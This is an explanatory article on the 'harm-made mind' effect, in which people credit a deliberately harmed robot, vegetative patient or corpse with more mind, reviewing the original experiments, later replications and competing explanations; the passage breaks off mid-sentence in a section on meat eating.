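# The harm-made mind: why seeing something harmed leads people to credit it with a mind

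## What is the harm-made mind, and how was it first shown?

The harm-made mind is an effect in social psychology in which people who see someone deliberately harm an entity with little or no apparent mind credit it with more mind than they otherwise would. Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) named the effect in *The Harm-Made Mind* and reported five experiments on it. In one, every participant read the same description of a robot, George, and then one of two short stories about its caretaker, Dr. Richardson. In one story, Richardson envied the robot's creator and frequently stabbed a scalpel into George's sensors. In the other, Richardson frequently re-oiled George's circuits. People who read about the scalpel rated George as more capable of feeling pain, and rated its mind higher overall, than people who read about the oil. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) later reused the text about George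 word for word in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*.

Psychologists call this kind of judgment "mind perception". It means crediting another entity with mental capacities, whether or not it has them. The ratings measure readers' judgments, so they are not evidence about whether a robot can feel a scalpel.

People ordinarily think that kicking a dog is wrong and kicking a stone is not, because the dog can feel it. Ward and colleagues proposed that people also reason in the opposite direction: when an act seems wrong, they infer that its target has a mind that must have suffered. Adrian Ward put this more strongly in the Association for Psychological Science's announcement of the paper, *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*: "Minds don't create morality, morality creates minds." The experiments support the second half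 of that slogan, but they don't rule out that people also reason from minds to morality. Ward thought the effect might help explain why two people can see quite different capacities for thought and feeling in the same fetus, comatose patient or lab rat. If so, better science about what a fetus or a patient can feel may do little to settle the moral dispute, because each side's moral view already shapes what it perceives.

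### Experience, agency and the two moral roles

To say that people see "more mind" in something, researchers need a measure of perceived mind. The measure used in the 2013 experiments came from a survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. It covered 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God and a sociable robot, Kismet. Respondents completed 2,399 surveys, in each of which they compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on a single question, such as which of the two is more able to feel pain. Different surveys used different questions, 18 of which were about mental capacities. A factor analysis, which finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together, sorted the 18 capacities into two groups.

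Eleven of the 18 capacities make up *experience*, the perceived capacity to feel: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The other seven make up *agency*, the perceived capacity to plan, intend and act: self-control, morality, memory, recognizing emotions, planning, communication and thought. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for 8%, so the characters differed mostly in how much respondents thought they could feel.

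The survey also included moral questions, and the answers correlated with different dimensions. Respondents' views on which character would more deserve punishment for causing a death correlated more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). Their reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). Gray and colleagues connected this to an old distinction in ethics, linking agency to the moral agent, who does right or wrong and is responsible for it, and experience to the moral patient, to whom right or wrong is done and who has a claim not to be hurt.

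In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) argue that a moral event needs two parties. A theft needs a thief, since otherwise the missing object is merely lost, and it needs a victim, since otherwise the taker has merely acquired something. They expected people to apply this template when judging others, with two results. Someone who fills one role would seem unfit for the other, so people would not easily see a villain as a victim. And when one member of the pair clearly fills a role, people would see the other member in the complementary role.

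In the opening experiment, researchers told 69 people, recruited in dining halls, shopping centers and train stations, that Sam had pushed a tray of glasses off a table and that a shard had cut Roger's leg. Pictures showed Sam and Roger each as either 5 or 25 years old. Participants held a five-year-old Sam less responsible than an adult Sam, and thought a five-year-old Roger felt more pain than an adult Roger from the same cut.

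### Why pain should come first

The harm-made mind follows from applying the expectation about complementary roles to a victim that seems to have no mind. Psychologists call the mechanism dyadic completion, a proposed tendency to infer one half of the agent-patient pair after seeing the other.

In the scalpel case, Richardson is an obvious moral agent because of the envy and the repeated stabbing. There is no obvious moral patient, because most people do not think a robot can suffer. An observer who still senses a wrong completes the pair by treating the robot as the patient. A moral patient must above all be able to be hurt, so perceived pain should rise first. Other capacities should follow, since a thing that feels pain is presumably aware, and a thing that is aware may also fear, want and remember. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017)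 extended this reasoning to kind acts, proposing that someone who sees a robot receive help should credit it with pleasure, the capacity that a beneficiary needs.

Dyadic completion is specific enough to be tested. The evidence would count against it if harm raised ratings of hunger or planning but not pain, or if people credited a victim with as much additional mind after an accident as after an attack. The 2013 experiments could have detected either result.

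### How little mind people start from

The effect concerns what the researchers call liminal minds, entities whose minds seem doubtful or minimal. In the 2007 ratings, people credited the vegetative man with some experience and little agency, the dead woman with neither, and the robot with agency but little experience.

In the first experiment of *More Dead than Dead* (2011), the psychologists Kurt Gray, Anne Knickman and Daniel Wegner gave 201 people a story about David, whose car was hit head-on by a truck. Depending on the version, David recovered, died or entered a persistent vegetative state. Participants then rated their agreement with six statements about his mind, such as that he has emotions and feelings, is aware of his environment, or can remember the events of his life, on a scale from -3 to 3. Ratings averaged 1.77 when David recovered, -0.29 when he died and -1.73 when he was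 in a vegetative state, so participants attributed less mind to him in a vegetative state than when he was dead.

That ordering depended heavily on the questions. Gomes, Parrott and Shepherd (2015), in *More Dead than Dead?*, pointed out that the vegetative story said David's entire brain was destroyed except for the part that kept him breathing, which nearly determines the answer. They also noticed that the statements didn't specify a time. Nobody denies that Anna Karenina loves her son on the ground that she is dead by the end of the novel, and a reader asked whether the dead David "has a personality" may likewise be thinking of his life. With the original questions, Gomes and colleagues found the original pattern. The dead David scored 0.43 and the vegetative David scored -1.50, or -0.23 when the story left out the destroyed brain. When they began each statement with "after his death"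 or "after his accident", the dead David's score fell to -1.70, about the same as the -1.68 for the vegetative David in the milder story. The David with the destroyed brain scored -2.12, which was no longer reliably lower than the dead David's score.

So on reflection, people put both the vegetative and the dead near the bottom of the scale, rather than treating the vegetative as more dead than the dead. Because a change of wording can shift their ratings by two points, it is safer to compare groups who answer identical questions about an identical victim, as the harm experiments do. Some readers of a story about a corpse may really be rating the person who once lived, but they should do so whether or not anyone has harmed the body, so the difference between the groups should remain.

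### Ann, George and the corpse

The first of the 2013 experiments used a story about Ann, a permanently vegetative patient. Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind* gives the fullest public account of it. Ann did not respond to stimuli, depended entirely on hospital staff, could not feel pain and had no prospect of recovery. In the control version, her nurse looked after her properly. In the harm version, the nurse unplugged her food supply every night, hoping to starve her and collect money promised by a distant relative named in Ann's will. Participants rated Ann's awareness, agency and ability to feel pain, which together gave an overall score for mind. Those who read the harm version gave her a higher score. Participants had been told that Ann could not feel pain, so it is hard to explain the result as a reasonable guess from missing information.

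George, a robot, came next. Both groups were told that George could perform several thousand motor movements and had "surprising emotional capabilities", including the ability to detect and show happiness, surprise and fear. Participants rated George higher on pain, and on mind in general, when the robot was stabbed. Wieringa and colleagues suspected that the description enlarged this effect by making George a plausible victim from the start. They based their own measures on the 2013 ones, so theirs show roughly what the original participants had to answer. Participants rated how far they agreed that the robot could feel pain. Other items, which Ward and colleagues had selected from the 2007 list for reasons Wieringa and colleagues found unclear, covered the rest of the mind, and separate items covered whether George was conscious. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*,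 also adapted the 2013 measure; their version covers personality, desire, feelings, emotions, pleasure, hunger, fear, and consciousness of oneself and of the world.

Two features of the George story complicate the comparison. First, Richardson stabs the robot because he envies its creator, so readers might well see the creator, who has an ordinary mind, as the real victim. Wieringa and colleagues were concerned enough about this to change the motive in their second experiment. Second, the control story isn't neutral, because re-oiling George is a kindness and, under the theory, kindness also makes its recipient a patient. If readers credited the oiled George with a little more mind because he was cared for, the difference between the groups understates the effect of harm.

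In the third experiment, people who read about a mortician violating a corpse attributed more mind to it than people who read of no harm to it. This is perhaps the purest of the three cases, because a corpse, unlike a vegetative patient, is not alive and, unlike a robot that displays fear, does not behave as if it felt something.

According to the Association for Psychological Science, people attributed "full" minds to the harmed entities, with emotions, hunger, self-control and planning for the future as well as pain. This fits dyadic completion less neatly than it may seem to. Self-control and planning belong to agency, and Gray and Wegner had argued in 2009 that people see moral patients as having *less* agency. On that argument, a harmed robot should gain feeling and, if anything, lose some capacity to plan. One possible explanation comes from the same 2009 paper, where Gray and Wegner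 noted that the 2007 ratings fit a different pair of axes just as well, one for how much mind an entity has in total and the other for whether that mind leans toward agency or experience. An entity that starts with almost no mind could then gain a lot of it, including the capacity to plan, and still lean toward experience.

### Does pain carry the effect?

Ward and colleagues also made a claim about the route: harm raises perceived pain, and perceived pain raises perceived mind. The statistical method behind such claims is mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into parts. Suppose that the stabbing adds 0.6 points to the average pain rating, and that among people who read the same story, each extra point of pain goes with 0.5 extra points of mind. (Both numbers are invented.) The product, 0.3, is the *indirect effect*, the part that runs through pain. If people who read about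 the stabbing rate George's mind 0.4 points higher in all, that is the *total effect*, and the 0.1 left over is the *direct effect*:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of harm on pain × effect of pain on mind)

In the 2013 data, the indirect effect through pain and the total effect were both positive, as dyadic completion predicts.

This analysis is weaker evidence than the basic comparison between groups. The experimenters decided at random who read about the scalpel, so the story must have caused the difference in pain ratings, but they did not assign the pain ratings themselves. A reader who is inclined to see robots as half alive will rate George high on pain and on everything else, so the ratings will be correlated whether or not one causes the other. Pain was also among the capacities that clustered most tightly with hunger and fear in the 2007 survey, so we would expect it to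 predict ratings of those. The results are consistent with pain coming first, but to show that it does, one would have to change perceived pain by some other means and see whether the other ratings change.

### Accidents, and the size of the effect

The fourth experiment compared intended with unintended harm. This comparison tests the theory because accidental harm to a robot or a patient involves no wrongdoer, so observers have no need to infer a victim with a mind. Wieringa and colleagues report that unintended harm did not affect mind perception in the way intended harm did. This result rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any vivid description of injury raises the ratings by making people think about feelings.

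How large were these differences? Psychologists usually answer with an effect size, a measure of how big a difference is that does not depend on the units of the scale. The common one for two groups is Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (mean of the harm group − mean of the control group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's rating and their group's average, so *d* measures the gap between the groups relative to the ordinary disagreement within them. In the 2011 study, for example, the average ratings of the dead David and the vegetative David differed by 1.44 points, and the standard deviations within the two groups were 1.76 and 1.36, which gives a *d* of about 0.9.

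The smallest effect that Ward and colleagues reported in 2013 was *d* = 0.38, according to Wieringa and colleagues. If ratings in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen reader of the harm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the control story about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the story made no difference. That is too small a difference to notice in conversation with a few people, and Wieringa and colleagues calculated that an experiment would need 294 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting it. Later studies have tended to find smaller effects than the 2013 paper did.

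A difference between groups also doesn't show where their average ratings fall on the scale. People can credit a stabbed robot with more pain than an oiled one and still, on the whole, deny that it feels any. "Attributing a mind" to George may therefore mean disagreeing a little less firmly that it has one.

### Sharon, who lost mind

The fifth experiment used a different kind of victim, a fully conscious adult woman named Sharon. Her boss physically abused her in the harm version of the story and behaved normally in the control version. This time the result reversed, and readers of the abuse story rated Sharon as less able to feel pain and as having less mind overall.

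Ward and colleagues had a reason to look for this, because separate research had found that victims are often dehumanized. Dehumanization is the denial of human qualities, including mental capacities, to a person or other entity. Küster and Swiderska describe two forms. In the mechanistic form, people deny others the capacity to feel and regard them as something like automata. In the animalistic form, they deny others the capacities that separate humans from animals, which are mostly those of agency. Küster and Swiderska cite a study of attitudes after natural disasters in which Italian participants dehumanized Japanese people mechanistically and Haitians animalistically. Sharon's lower rating for pain is a loss of experience, so it is closer to the mechanistic form.

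Ward and colleagues reconciled the result for Sharon with those for Ann, George and the corpse by arguing that the effect of harm depends on the victim's mental status beforehand. In their account, harm leads people to see less of a mind in victims who plainly have one and more of a mind in victims who seem to lack one. According to Live Science, they suggested that researchers look for the point at which people stop humanizing victims and begin to dehumanize them.

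There may be no such threshold. Küster and Swiderska point out that the 2013 studies may have run into the ends of the rating scale. A corpse's ratings start near the bottom, so they can rise a lot but barely fall, while a healthy woman's start near the top and can barely rise. Harm might therefore set off both processes for every victim, adding mind by completing the moral pair and removing it by dehumanization, with each experiment able to detect only one of them. The limits of the scale would not by themselves raise the corpse's ratings or lower Sharon's, so the differences between groups are still real. But they don't establish that harm has opposite effects on two kinds of victim. Testing that would require victims whose ratings start near the middle of the scale, and the 2013 paper has none.

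## Has the effect been replicated?

The effect has been replicated only in part. Researchers outside the original team have repeatedly found that people give a harmed robot higher pain ratings than an unharmed one, though by a smaller margin than in 2013. It is less clear whether harm also raises ratings of the robot's mind as a whole. It did in experiments with pictures, but not in the two closest replications of the story about George, the stabbed robot. The 2013 experiments also found that people credit conscious victims with less mind when they are harmed, but experiments with pictures found the opposite. A literature search in December 2026 found no independent replication with the vegetative patient or the corpse, so the original experiments are still the only evidence for those two victims. The search also found no replication from 2025 or 2026 with any victim.

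### Burned faces, tasers and flowers

Participants in the 2013 research read stories, whereas Swiderska and Küster (2018), in *Avatars in Pain*, showed people images of robotic and human-like avatars, some with a facial wound. Participants attributed more mind to the wounded avatars of both kinds, regardless of how much mind they saw in the unwounded versions. In a mediation analysis, perceived pain mediated the increase in experience, while perceived pain and empathy together mediated the increase in agency.

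Swiderska and Küster concluded that harm may raise perceived mind even when it seems unintentional. That is hard to reconcile with dyadic completion, which requires a wrongdoer. Because the pictures showed a wound but no culprit, it also seems possible again that any vivid injury raises the ratings, at least in pictures. The 2013 comparison with accidents had seemed to rule that out.

In their next experiment, Küster and Swiderska separated the injury from the intention. Each of 253 participants saw one of eight images. The face was human or robotic, always with a neutral expression. It had a moderately severe burn on one side or no burn, and someone pointed a taser at it or offered it a flower. Participants then rated the avatar's capacity for pain and nine other capacities, all related to feeling or consciousness. Küster and Swiderska left out agency because they considered it a trait of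 moral agents, not moral patients.

The burn raised perceived experience and accounted for about 3% of the variation in those ratings after setting aside the variation explained by the other factors (partial eta squared = .03). By the same measure, it accounted for 4% of the variation in pain ratings. Whether the face was human or robotic accounted for far more, 37% for experience and 35% for pain. The choice between taser and flower made no significant difference to either rating.

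If deliberate malice is what creates a victim's mind, the taser should have done something. But there are at least three reasons not to make too much of its failure:

- The flower is a moral act too, so both gestures might have raised the ratings equally. No image lacked a gesture, so the experiment can't tell.
- Participants barely thought it wrong to point a taser at the robot. On a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right), they put it at 3.63, compared with 2.29 for the human face. An observer who sees no wrong has no moral pair to complete.
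- The sample was large enough to detect a difference of about *d* = 0.36 four times out of five. It would often have missed a smaller one.

Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. In a follow-up with 28 people, everyone recognized the weapon and the flower, and 27 interpreted the intentions as Küster and Swiderska had meant them. Scores on a separate dehumanization scale, with items about treating the avatar as an object or a means to an end, were also clearly lower with the flower. Those items seem to concern the person holding the taser at least as much as the avatar's mind.

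The effect looks weaker for robots in the averages for single images than in the overall figure. On the seven-point scale, the burn raised the robot's experience rating from 2.00 to 2.28 in the taser images and from 2.26 to 2.42 in the flower images. It raised the human face's rating from 4.19 to 4.42 with the taser and from 4.05 to 5.37 with the flower. A large part of the average effect therefore came from the image in which a burned human is offered a flower. With only about 30 people per image, this pattern could easily be chance, and the test for a difference between human and robotic faces was not significant (*p* = .139). Still, the 3% is an average over both faces, so quoting it as the effect of harm on robots would be a mistake.

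One pair of images comes close to the original stories, in which one caretaker attacked George and the other looked after him. The burned robot facing a taser scored 2.77 for pain, and the unburned robot facing a flower scored 1.93. Their experience ratings were 2.28 and 2.26. Küster and Swiderska did not test this pair on its own, and the comparison is small, but much larger samples also showed higher pain ratings without higher mind ratings.

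### The George story, repeated with 1,106 people

The best evidence comes from Wieringa and colleagues, who ran two close replications of the robot experiment. They preregistered both, publicly filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data so that they could not choose an analysis based on its results. After exclusions, Experiment 1 had 429 participants and Experiment 2 had 677, all recruited online through Prolific.

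In Experiment 1, Wieringa and colleagues reused the 2013 description of George and both stories about Dr. Richardson. They suspected that the original George's emotional abilities had enlarged the 2013 effect. To test this, they made one addition, an alternative description of George as an equally complex robot with no emotional abilities, which half the participants read.

For Experiment 2 they made Richardson George's creator and had him harm the robot because its upkeep bored him. This removed the envied creator, who might have seemed the real victim. They also stated that Richardson knew whether his actions were harmful to the robot. Finally, they replaced the statement that George "seems" sensitive to other people's emotions with one that he is, or, for the other robot, that he is not.

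Readers did judge the stabbing to be wrong. On a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), they rated Richardson's conduct at 2.33 in Experiment 1 and 2.72 in Experiment 2, compared with about 5.15 for the re-oiling in both. The stories conveyed wrongdoing much better than the picture of the taser did.

The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales, where 1 means strong disagreement that George has the capacity and 4 is the midpoint. "Mind" is the average rating across 18 capacities other than pain.

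| Experiment and robot | Pain, harmed | Pain, unharmed | Mind, harmed | Mind, unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with emotional abilities | 2.95 | 2.61 | 3.76 | 3.82 |
| 1, without | 2.09 | 1.84 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 2, with emotional abilities | 2.73 | 2.14 | 3.39 | 3.58 |
| 2, without | 1.57 | 1.34 | 2.17 | 2.00 |

Harm raised the pain rating in all four comparisons, by between 0.23 and 0.59 points. The overall effect of harm was statistically significant in both experiments (*F* = 6.05 and 14.41; a larger *F* means the difference is harder to attribute to chance). But every average was at least a full point below the midpoint. Fewer readers of the scalpel story strongly disagreed that George feels pain, but they did not come to believe that he does.

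Wieringa and colleagues report these effects as 1% and 2% of the variation in pain ratings. An approximate conversion, *d* ≈ 2√(*F*/*N*), which is not in their paper, allows a comparison with 2013:

- Experiment 1: 2√(6.05/429) ≈ 0.24
- Experiment 2: 2√(14.41/677) ≈ 0.29

The smallest effect in the 2013 paper was *d* = 0.38, so these are roughly two-thirds and three-quarters as large. Wieringa and colleagues call their effect significantly smaller than the original, but their confidence intervals are less decisive. A *d* of 0.38 corresponds to about 3.5% of the variation, which is below the intervals' upper limits of 4.4% in Experiment 1 and 4.7% in Experiment 2. The effect is probably smaller than those in the 2013 paper, but it could be as large as the smallest of them.

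Experiment 2 gives much stronger evidence for the pain result than Experiment 1. Wieringa and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which give how many times more probable the data are under one statistical model than under another. Dividing the figures they report shows that adding harm to a model that already includes George's emotional abilities makes the pain ratings only about twice as probable in Experiment 1, which is weak support, but about 85 times as probable in Experiment 2. It was reasonable to doubt the pain result after Experiment 1, but Experiment 2 should have removed most of that doubt. Experiment 2 also removed the worry about the envied creator, since the effect persisted in a story where the creator held the scalpel.

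Giving the robot emotional abilities raised pain ratings overall by about 0.59 in Experiment 1 and 0.80 in Experiment 2, by the same conversion. That is well over twice the effect of harm, but there was no good evidence that emotional abilities increased the effect of harm itself. The gap between the stabbed and the oiled robot was wider for the emotional George in both experiments, but the difference was not significant in either. Whether emotional abilities inflate the effect is not quite settled, because Wieringa and colleagues point out that the scalpel goes into George's sensors, which may have undercut the description of a robot that detects emotions. The results do show that harm can slightly raise pain ratings even for a robot that readers have just learned has no emotional abilities.

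The stabbing changed readers' view of Richardson far more than their view of George. In Experiment 1, it accounted for 36% of the variation in ratings of how helpful and caring Richardson is, and in Experiment 2, it accounted for 22%.

### More pain, but no more mind

The replications differ from the original in the last two columns of the table. In 2013, readers gave the stabbed George more mind overall, but in the replications they didn't. The mind rating went down slightly for the emotional robot in both experiments, stayed the same for the plain robot in Experiment 1 and went up slightly for it in Experiment 2. The total effect of harm on mind was −0.05 points in Experiment 1 and −0.01 in Experiment 2.

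The 95% confidence interval in Experiment 2 runs from −0.17 to 0.15, so any true increase is unlikely to be much more than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. That is a *d* of about 0.14, well below any effect in the 2013 paper, so the difference in results isn't due to too few participants.

Even so, Wieringa and colleagues write that they replicated the harm-made mind. Their reason lies in the mediation analysis. In Experiment 1, harm added about 0.3 points of perceived pain, and each extra point of pain went with a little under half a point of mind, which gives an indirect effect of 0.13. The remaining direct effect was negative:

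- Experiment 1: 0.13 (indirect) − 0.18 (direct) = −0.05 (total)
- Experiment 2: 0.20 (indirect) − 0.21 (direct) = −0.01 (total)

All four components differ significantly from zero, but neither total does, because each total adds two effects with opposite signs that offset each other. Statisticians call this suppression. The negative effect means that, among readers who gave George the same pain rating, those who read the scalpel story tended to rate the rest of his mind about 0.2 points lower than those who read the oil story.

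Wieringa and colleagues interpret this as support for dyadic completion, and they had preregistered both of its steps. Harm led people to see more pain, and people who saw more pain saw more mind. They think another process, which they take to be dehumanization, worked in the opposite direction.

A sceptic can instead read the same numbers as two failures to replicate the 2013 paper's claim that harm leads people to attribute more mind. Two large groups, formed at random, did not differ in how much mind they attributed, although only one had read about a stabbing.

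The sceptic is also right that the direct and indirect effects are not separate discoveries. They must add up to the total, so when the total is close to zero, any positive indirect effect comes with a negative direct effect of about the same size. The indirect effect also depends on the correlation between pain and mind ratings, which could arise just because some people rate robots generously on every question. To the extent that it did, both the 0.20 and the −0.21 are too large in magnitude, and the plainer description is that harm changed the pain rating and little else. The random assignment supports that description directly, whereas an explanation with two opposing processes needs further assumptions. The result for pain seems to have replicated, but not the result for mind as a whole.

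Wieringa and colleagues also analysed the two dimensions of mind, experience and agency, separately and concluded that the negative effect falls mainly on experience. The evidence for this difference is slight. The direct effects were −0.19 and −0.22 on experience, and −0.15 and −0.19 on agency. The effects on agency were not significant, but they were nearly as large.

In the picture experiment, the burn affected perceived experience through pain (0.30) and empathy (0.25), with no reliable effect left over, negative or otherwise. *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2023) reports something closer to suppression, although it measured how much people liked a robot, not how much mind they saw in it. Videos of the robot in a harmful situation made people like it more through empathy, but had a negative effect on liking once empathy was accounted for.

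Overall mind may have risen in 2013 and not here because the measures differed. Ward and colleagues used a selection of capacities, which may happen to contain the items that respond most, while Wieringa and colleagues used nearly the full list. The re-oiling can't easily explain the difference, because the original study included it too. Kindness to George could still have raised the ratings in the comparison group, but Wieringa and colleagues think this unlikely because their readers were bystanders. In the 2017 experiments of Tanibe and colleagues, repairing a robot increased its perceived mind only for participants who imagined doing the repair themselves. Wieringa and colleagues recommend testing a comparison story in which Richardson does nothing to George, which would show how much the re-oiling matters.

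### Victims other than robots

In the fifth experiment of *The Harm-Made Mind*, participants attributed less mind to Sharon, a fully conscious woman, when her boss abused her. This appears to conflict directly with the picture studies, where harm increased the mind attributed to human faces. The 2020 images are informative here because the unburned human avatar's mind ratings averaged 4.19 with the taser and 4.05 with the flower, almost at the midpoint. Unlike Sharon's ratings, which started near the top of the scale, the avatar's had room to move in either direction, and they rose.

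The avatar is an imperfect substitute for Sharon, though. A rating of 4 is low for a person, and Küster and Swiderska acknowledge that participants may have taken it for another artificial character with a more human face. The picture also didn't show anyone causing the burn. When the hand held a taser, the closest match to Sharon's abusive boss, the burn added only 0.23 points. The results are still evidence against a general rule that people attribute less mind to anything human-looking when it is harmed. Among direct tests of the harm-made mind, that one experiment from the 2013 paper remains the only evidence that harm reduces the mind observers attribute to people they know to be conscious.

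No one has retested the effect with the vegetative patient Ann or the corpse. These cases made the original claim relevant to disputes about patients and the dead. Results with the robot George are a poor guide to them, because readers know that Ann once had a mind, but nobody thinks George did. The comparison between intended and accidental harm also needs repeating, since both of Wieringa and colleagues' experiments compared deliberate harm with kindness and did not include accidental harm.

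If the effect on pain is around *d* = 0.27, the average of the two George replications, such a study with two groups would need nearly 600 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting it. The smallest effect from 2013 would require 294 for the same chance of detection.

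## Why would harm add mind, and when does it take mind away?

Dyadic completion is only one possible reason why people give a robot slightly higher pain ratings when someone deliberately harms it. They may also simply feel for anything that looks injured, or treat the story as information about what the robot is like. These explanations agree about a deliberate attack and differ about other events:

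| Explanation | Accident with a visible injury | Act of kindness | Attack by someone certain the robot can't feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyadic completion | No increase, since nobody did wrong | More perceived pleasure | More perceived pain, if the attack still seems wrong |
| Empathy with injury | More perceived pain | No increase | More perceived pain, if the injury is vivid |
| Inference from the story | Little or no increase | More perceived pleasure, if the helper seems to expect it | No increase |

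### Do people supply a victim automatically?

Dyadic completion is part of dyadic morality, the theory that people understand every moral wrong as an agent making a patient suffer. Its supporters think completion is automatic, so that people see a victim at once rather than inventing one later to justify their disapproval. Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward tested this in 2014 with "harmless" wrongs, offensive acts that seem to injure nobody. People who judged the acts under time pressure still saw victims in them. If people needed time to invent a victim, the time pressure should have prevented this.

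The harm-made mind also requires people to see the harmed thing itself as the victim. Someone who objects to cleaning a toilet with the national flag can see offended citizens as the victims, and citizens already have minds. For the effect to occur in the George story, the reader has to see the robot as the victim.

Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012), in *Is Anything Sacred Anymore?*, accept that one person intentionally hurting another is the archetype of wrongdoing, but deny that acts feel wrong only because people sense harm in them. One of them had worn a gold necklace, a gift from a late mother, for 25 years. It would have sold for perhaps $200, yet the thought of selling it for even 20 times that provoked moral revulsion. They also cite the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a large man in front of a train would save five workmen. Many people feel that the moral choice is not to push, although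 more people die that way.

Ditto and colleagues propose instead that people adjust their beliefs about intention, harm and wrongness until the beliefs fit together, which they call moral coherence. When an act feels wrong, people look for a culprit and a victim, and the worse it feels, the more suffering they ascribe to the victim. Ditto and colleagues give dyadic completion as an example of this process, so both sides of the dispute predict the harm-made mind. The two sides disagree about whether an act can feel wrong before people perceive any harm.

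The robot case supports the critics on that question. If readers condemned Richardson only because they had already perceived George's pain, they would have no missing pain to infer, so something else must make the stabbing seem wrong first. Defenders of dyadic morality have since revised their account to allow for this. They now hold that condemnation depends on a broken norm, negative feelings and perceived harm, each of which can strengthen the others. Stabbing a robot out of envy breaks a norm and is unpleasant to read about, which may be enough to start the process.

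The defenders also reply that critics decide for themselves which acts are harmless, when the participants often see harm in them. This is a fair point, but once harm includes damage to souls and traditions, it becomes hard to imagine a wrong that would count against the theory. The prediction about George doesn't have this problem, because it concerns a pain rating that could have stayed the same.

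### Empathy

Empathy can explain some results that dyadic completion has trouble with. A wound on an avatar's face raised ratings of its mind even with no culprit in the picture, and a burn did the same whether the hand in front of the face held a taser or a flower. An empathic reaction to the injury would produce both results. Küster and Swiderska also point to evidence that people empathize more with robots that look human, so empathy may matter more for pictures of faces than for a written story about a machine with sensors.

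The main evidence against the empathy explanation is a 2013 comparison in which attacks led people to credit the victim with more mind, but accidents did not. But intention may increase empathy. Ditto and colleagues cite research in which an electric shock seemed more painful when someone gave it on purpose. If deliberate injuries look more painful in general, comparing them with accidents can't cleanly separate empathy from dyadic completion. An experiment would have to keep the injury the same and change only how wrong the act seems, for instance by giving the attacker a good reason for it.

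There is also some evidence that callous people see less feeling in robots. Before the story, Tanibe and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire on psychopathy, here meaning a callous attitude to others. People who scored higher thought the robot was less able to feel pleasure. Psychopathy accounted for about 9% of the variation in those ratings, compared with 4% for whether anyone had helped the robot. The correlation fits an explanation based on empathy, but people may also become callous towards things because they see little feeling in them.

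### Kindness

If people complete moral pairs, they should infer a beneficiary from a benefactor as much as they infer a victim from an attacker. Tanibe and colleagues ran the main test of this. They asked 129 people in Japan to imagine HK-12, a relative's housework robot, which had broken down and was waving its arms meaninglessly. In some versions, either the participant or the relative worried about HK-12 and repaired it with a screwdriver. In others, one of them just moved it to the next room.

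People who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves rated it as more capable of pleasure than people who imagined moving it. When the relative did the repair, the ratings didn't differ at all. Across all the capacities for experience, the increase among people who imagined doing the repair was weaker and not significant (*p* = .087). This resembles the George replications, where only pain ratings rose. In both cases the increase was in the capacity that the moral role requires, which is dyadic completion's most distinctive prediction.

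The stories differed in more than kindness, since only the helper was worried about the robot and only the repaired robot worked again afterwards. But both differences were also present when the relative did the repairing, so neither explains why only people who imagined helping responded. However, with about 32 people reading each version, a modest effect among observers could easily have gone unnoticed.

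Tanibe and colleagues suggest that it matters who repairs the machine because people have readier access to their own good intentions than to a relative's, which makes the moral pair more salient to them. Self-justification could also explain it, since people who have gone to the trouble of repairing a machine have some reason to think it was worth the effort. People who imagined helping HK-12 also agreed more that it had moral rights and were more reluctant to throw it away. The pleasure ratings statistically accounted for both differences, as we would expect under either explanation.

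### What readers learn from the story

The remaining explanation is a conjecture. Readers know almost nothing about George, so they may reasonably treat his caretaker's behavior as a clue to whether he has a mind. People rarely torment things they think can't suffer. If Richardson, who works with George every day, keeps going back to stab his sensors, perhaps he knows that George suffers. Readers could draw this inference without completing a moral pair or feeling any empathy.

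This would explain why pain ratings rise more than others, and why accidents don't have the same effect, since an accident doesn't reveal what anyone believes about the robot. If this explanation is right, two of the changes that Wieringa and colleagues made to the story in Experiment 2 should have opposite effects. Stabbing out of boredom looks less like torment than stabbing out of envy, which should weaken the effect. But if Richardson knows whether his actions are harmful, his behavior is a better clue to the robot's mind, which should strengthen it. The effect survived, but it is hard to say what that means because the experiment made both changes at once.

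People draw conclusions about a robot from the way someone treats it. In a doctoral dissertation, Grundke reports two online experiments, with 559 and 396 participants, that used videos of a person harming a robot. Viewers' aversion to the robot came from its apparent incompetence and failure, and they seemed to care little that the person had caused its vulnerability. Seeming incompetent is very different from seeming to feel pain, but the videos clearly gave viewers information about the robot as well as a moral event to judge.

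This explanation fits the other victims from 2013 less well. Ann's nurse starved her for an inheritance, which a nurse could want just as much from a patient who feels nothing. A mortician who violates a corpse gives no sign of believing that the corpse can feel. Ratings rose in both cases, so if those results hold up, inference from the story can't be the whole explanation. It remains a plausible explanation for robots. Researchers could test it by telling readers that Richardson is certain George feels nothing, and asking how wrong the stabbing is and how much it hurts.

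### When harm lowers perceived mind

Ward and colleagues inferred from the lower ratings for Sharon, the abused employee, that whether harm adds mind or takes it away depends on how much mind the victim seems to have beforehand. Research on meat eating suggests that it may depend instead on what the observer would have to give up if the victim had a mind.

Many people care about animals and also eat them, which psychologists call the meat paradox. One way to live with this is to believe that the animals they eat have simple minds. In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated two earlier studies of this idea with 959 meat-eaters. In one part, participants rated animals from a list of 32, from gorillas to houseflies. The more mind participants saw in an animal, the less edible they thought it was (*r* = −0.45 across the 32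 animals).

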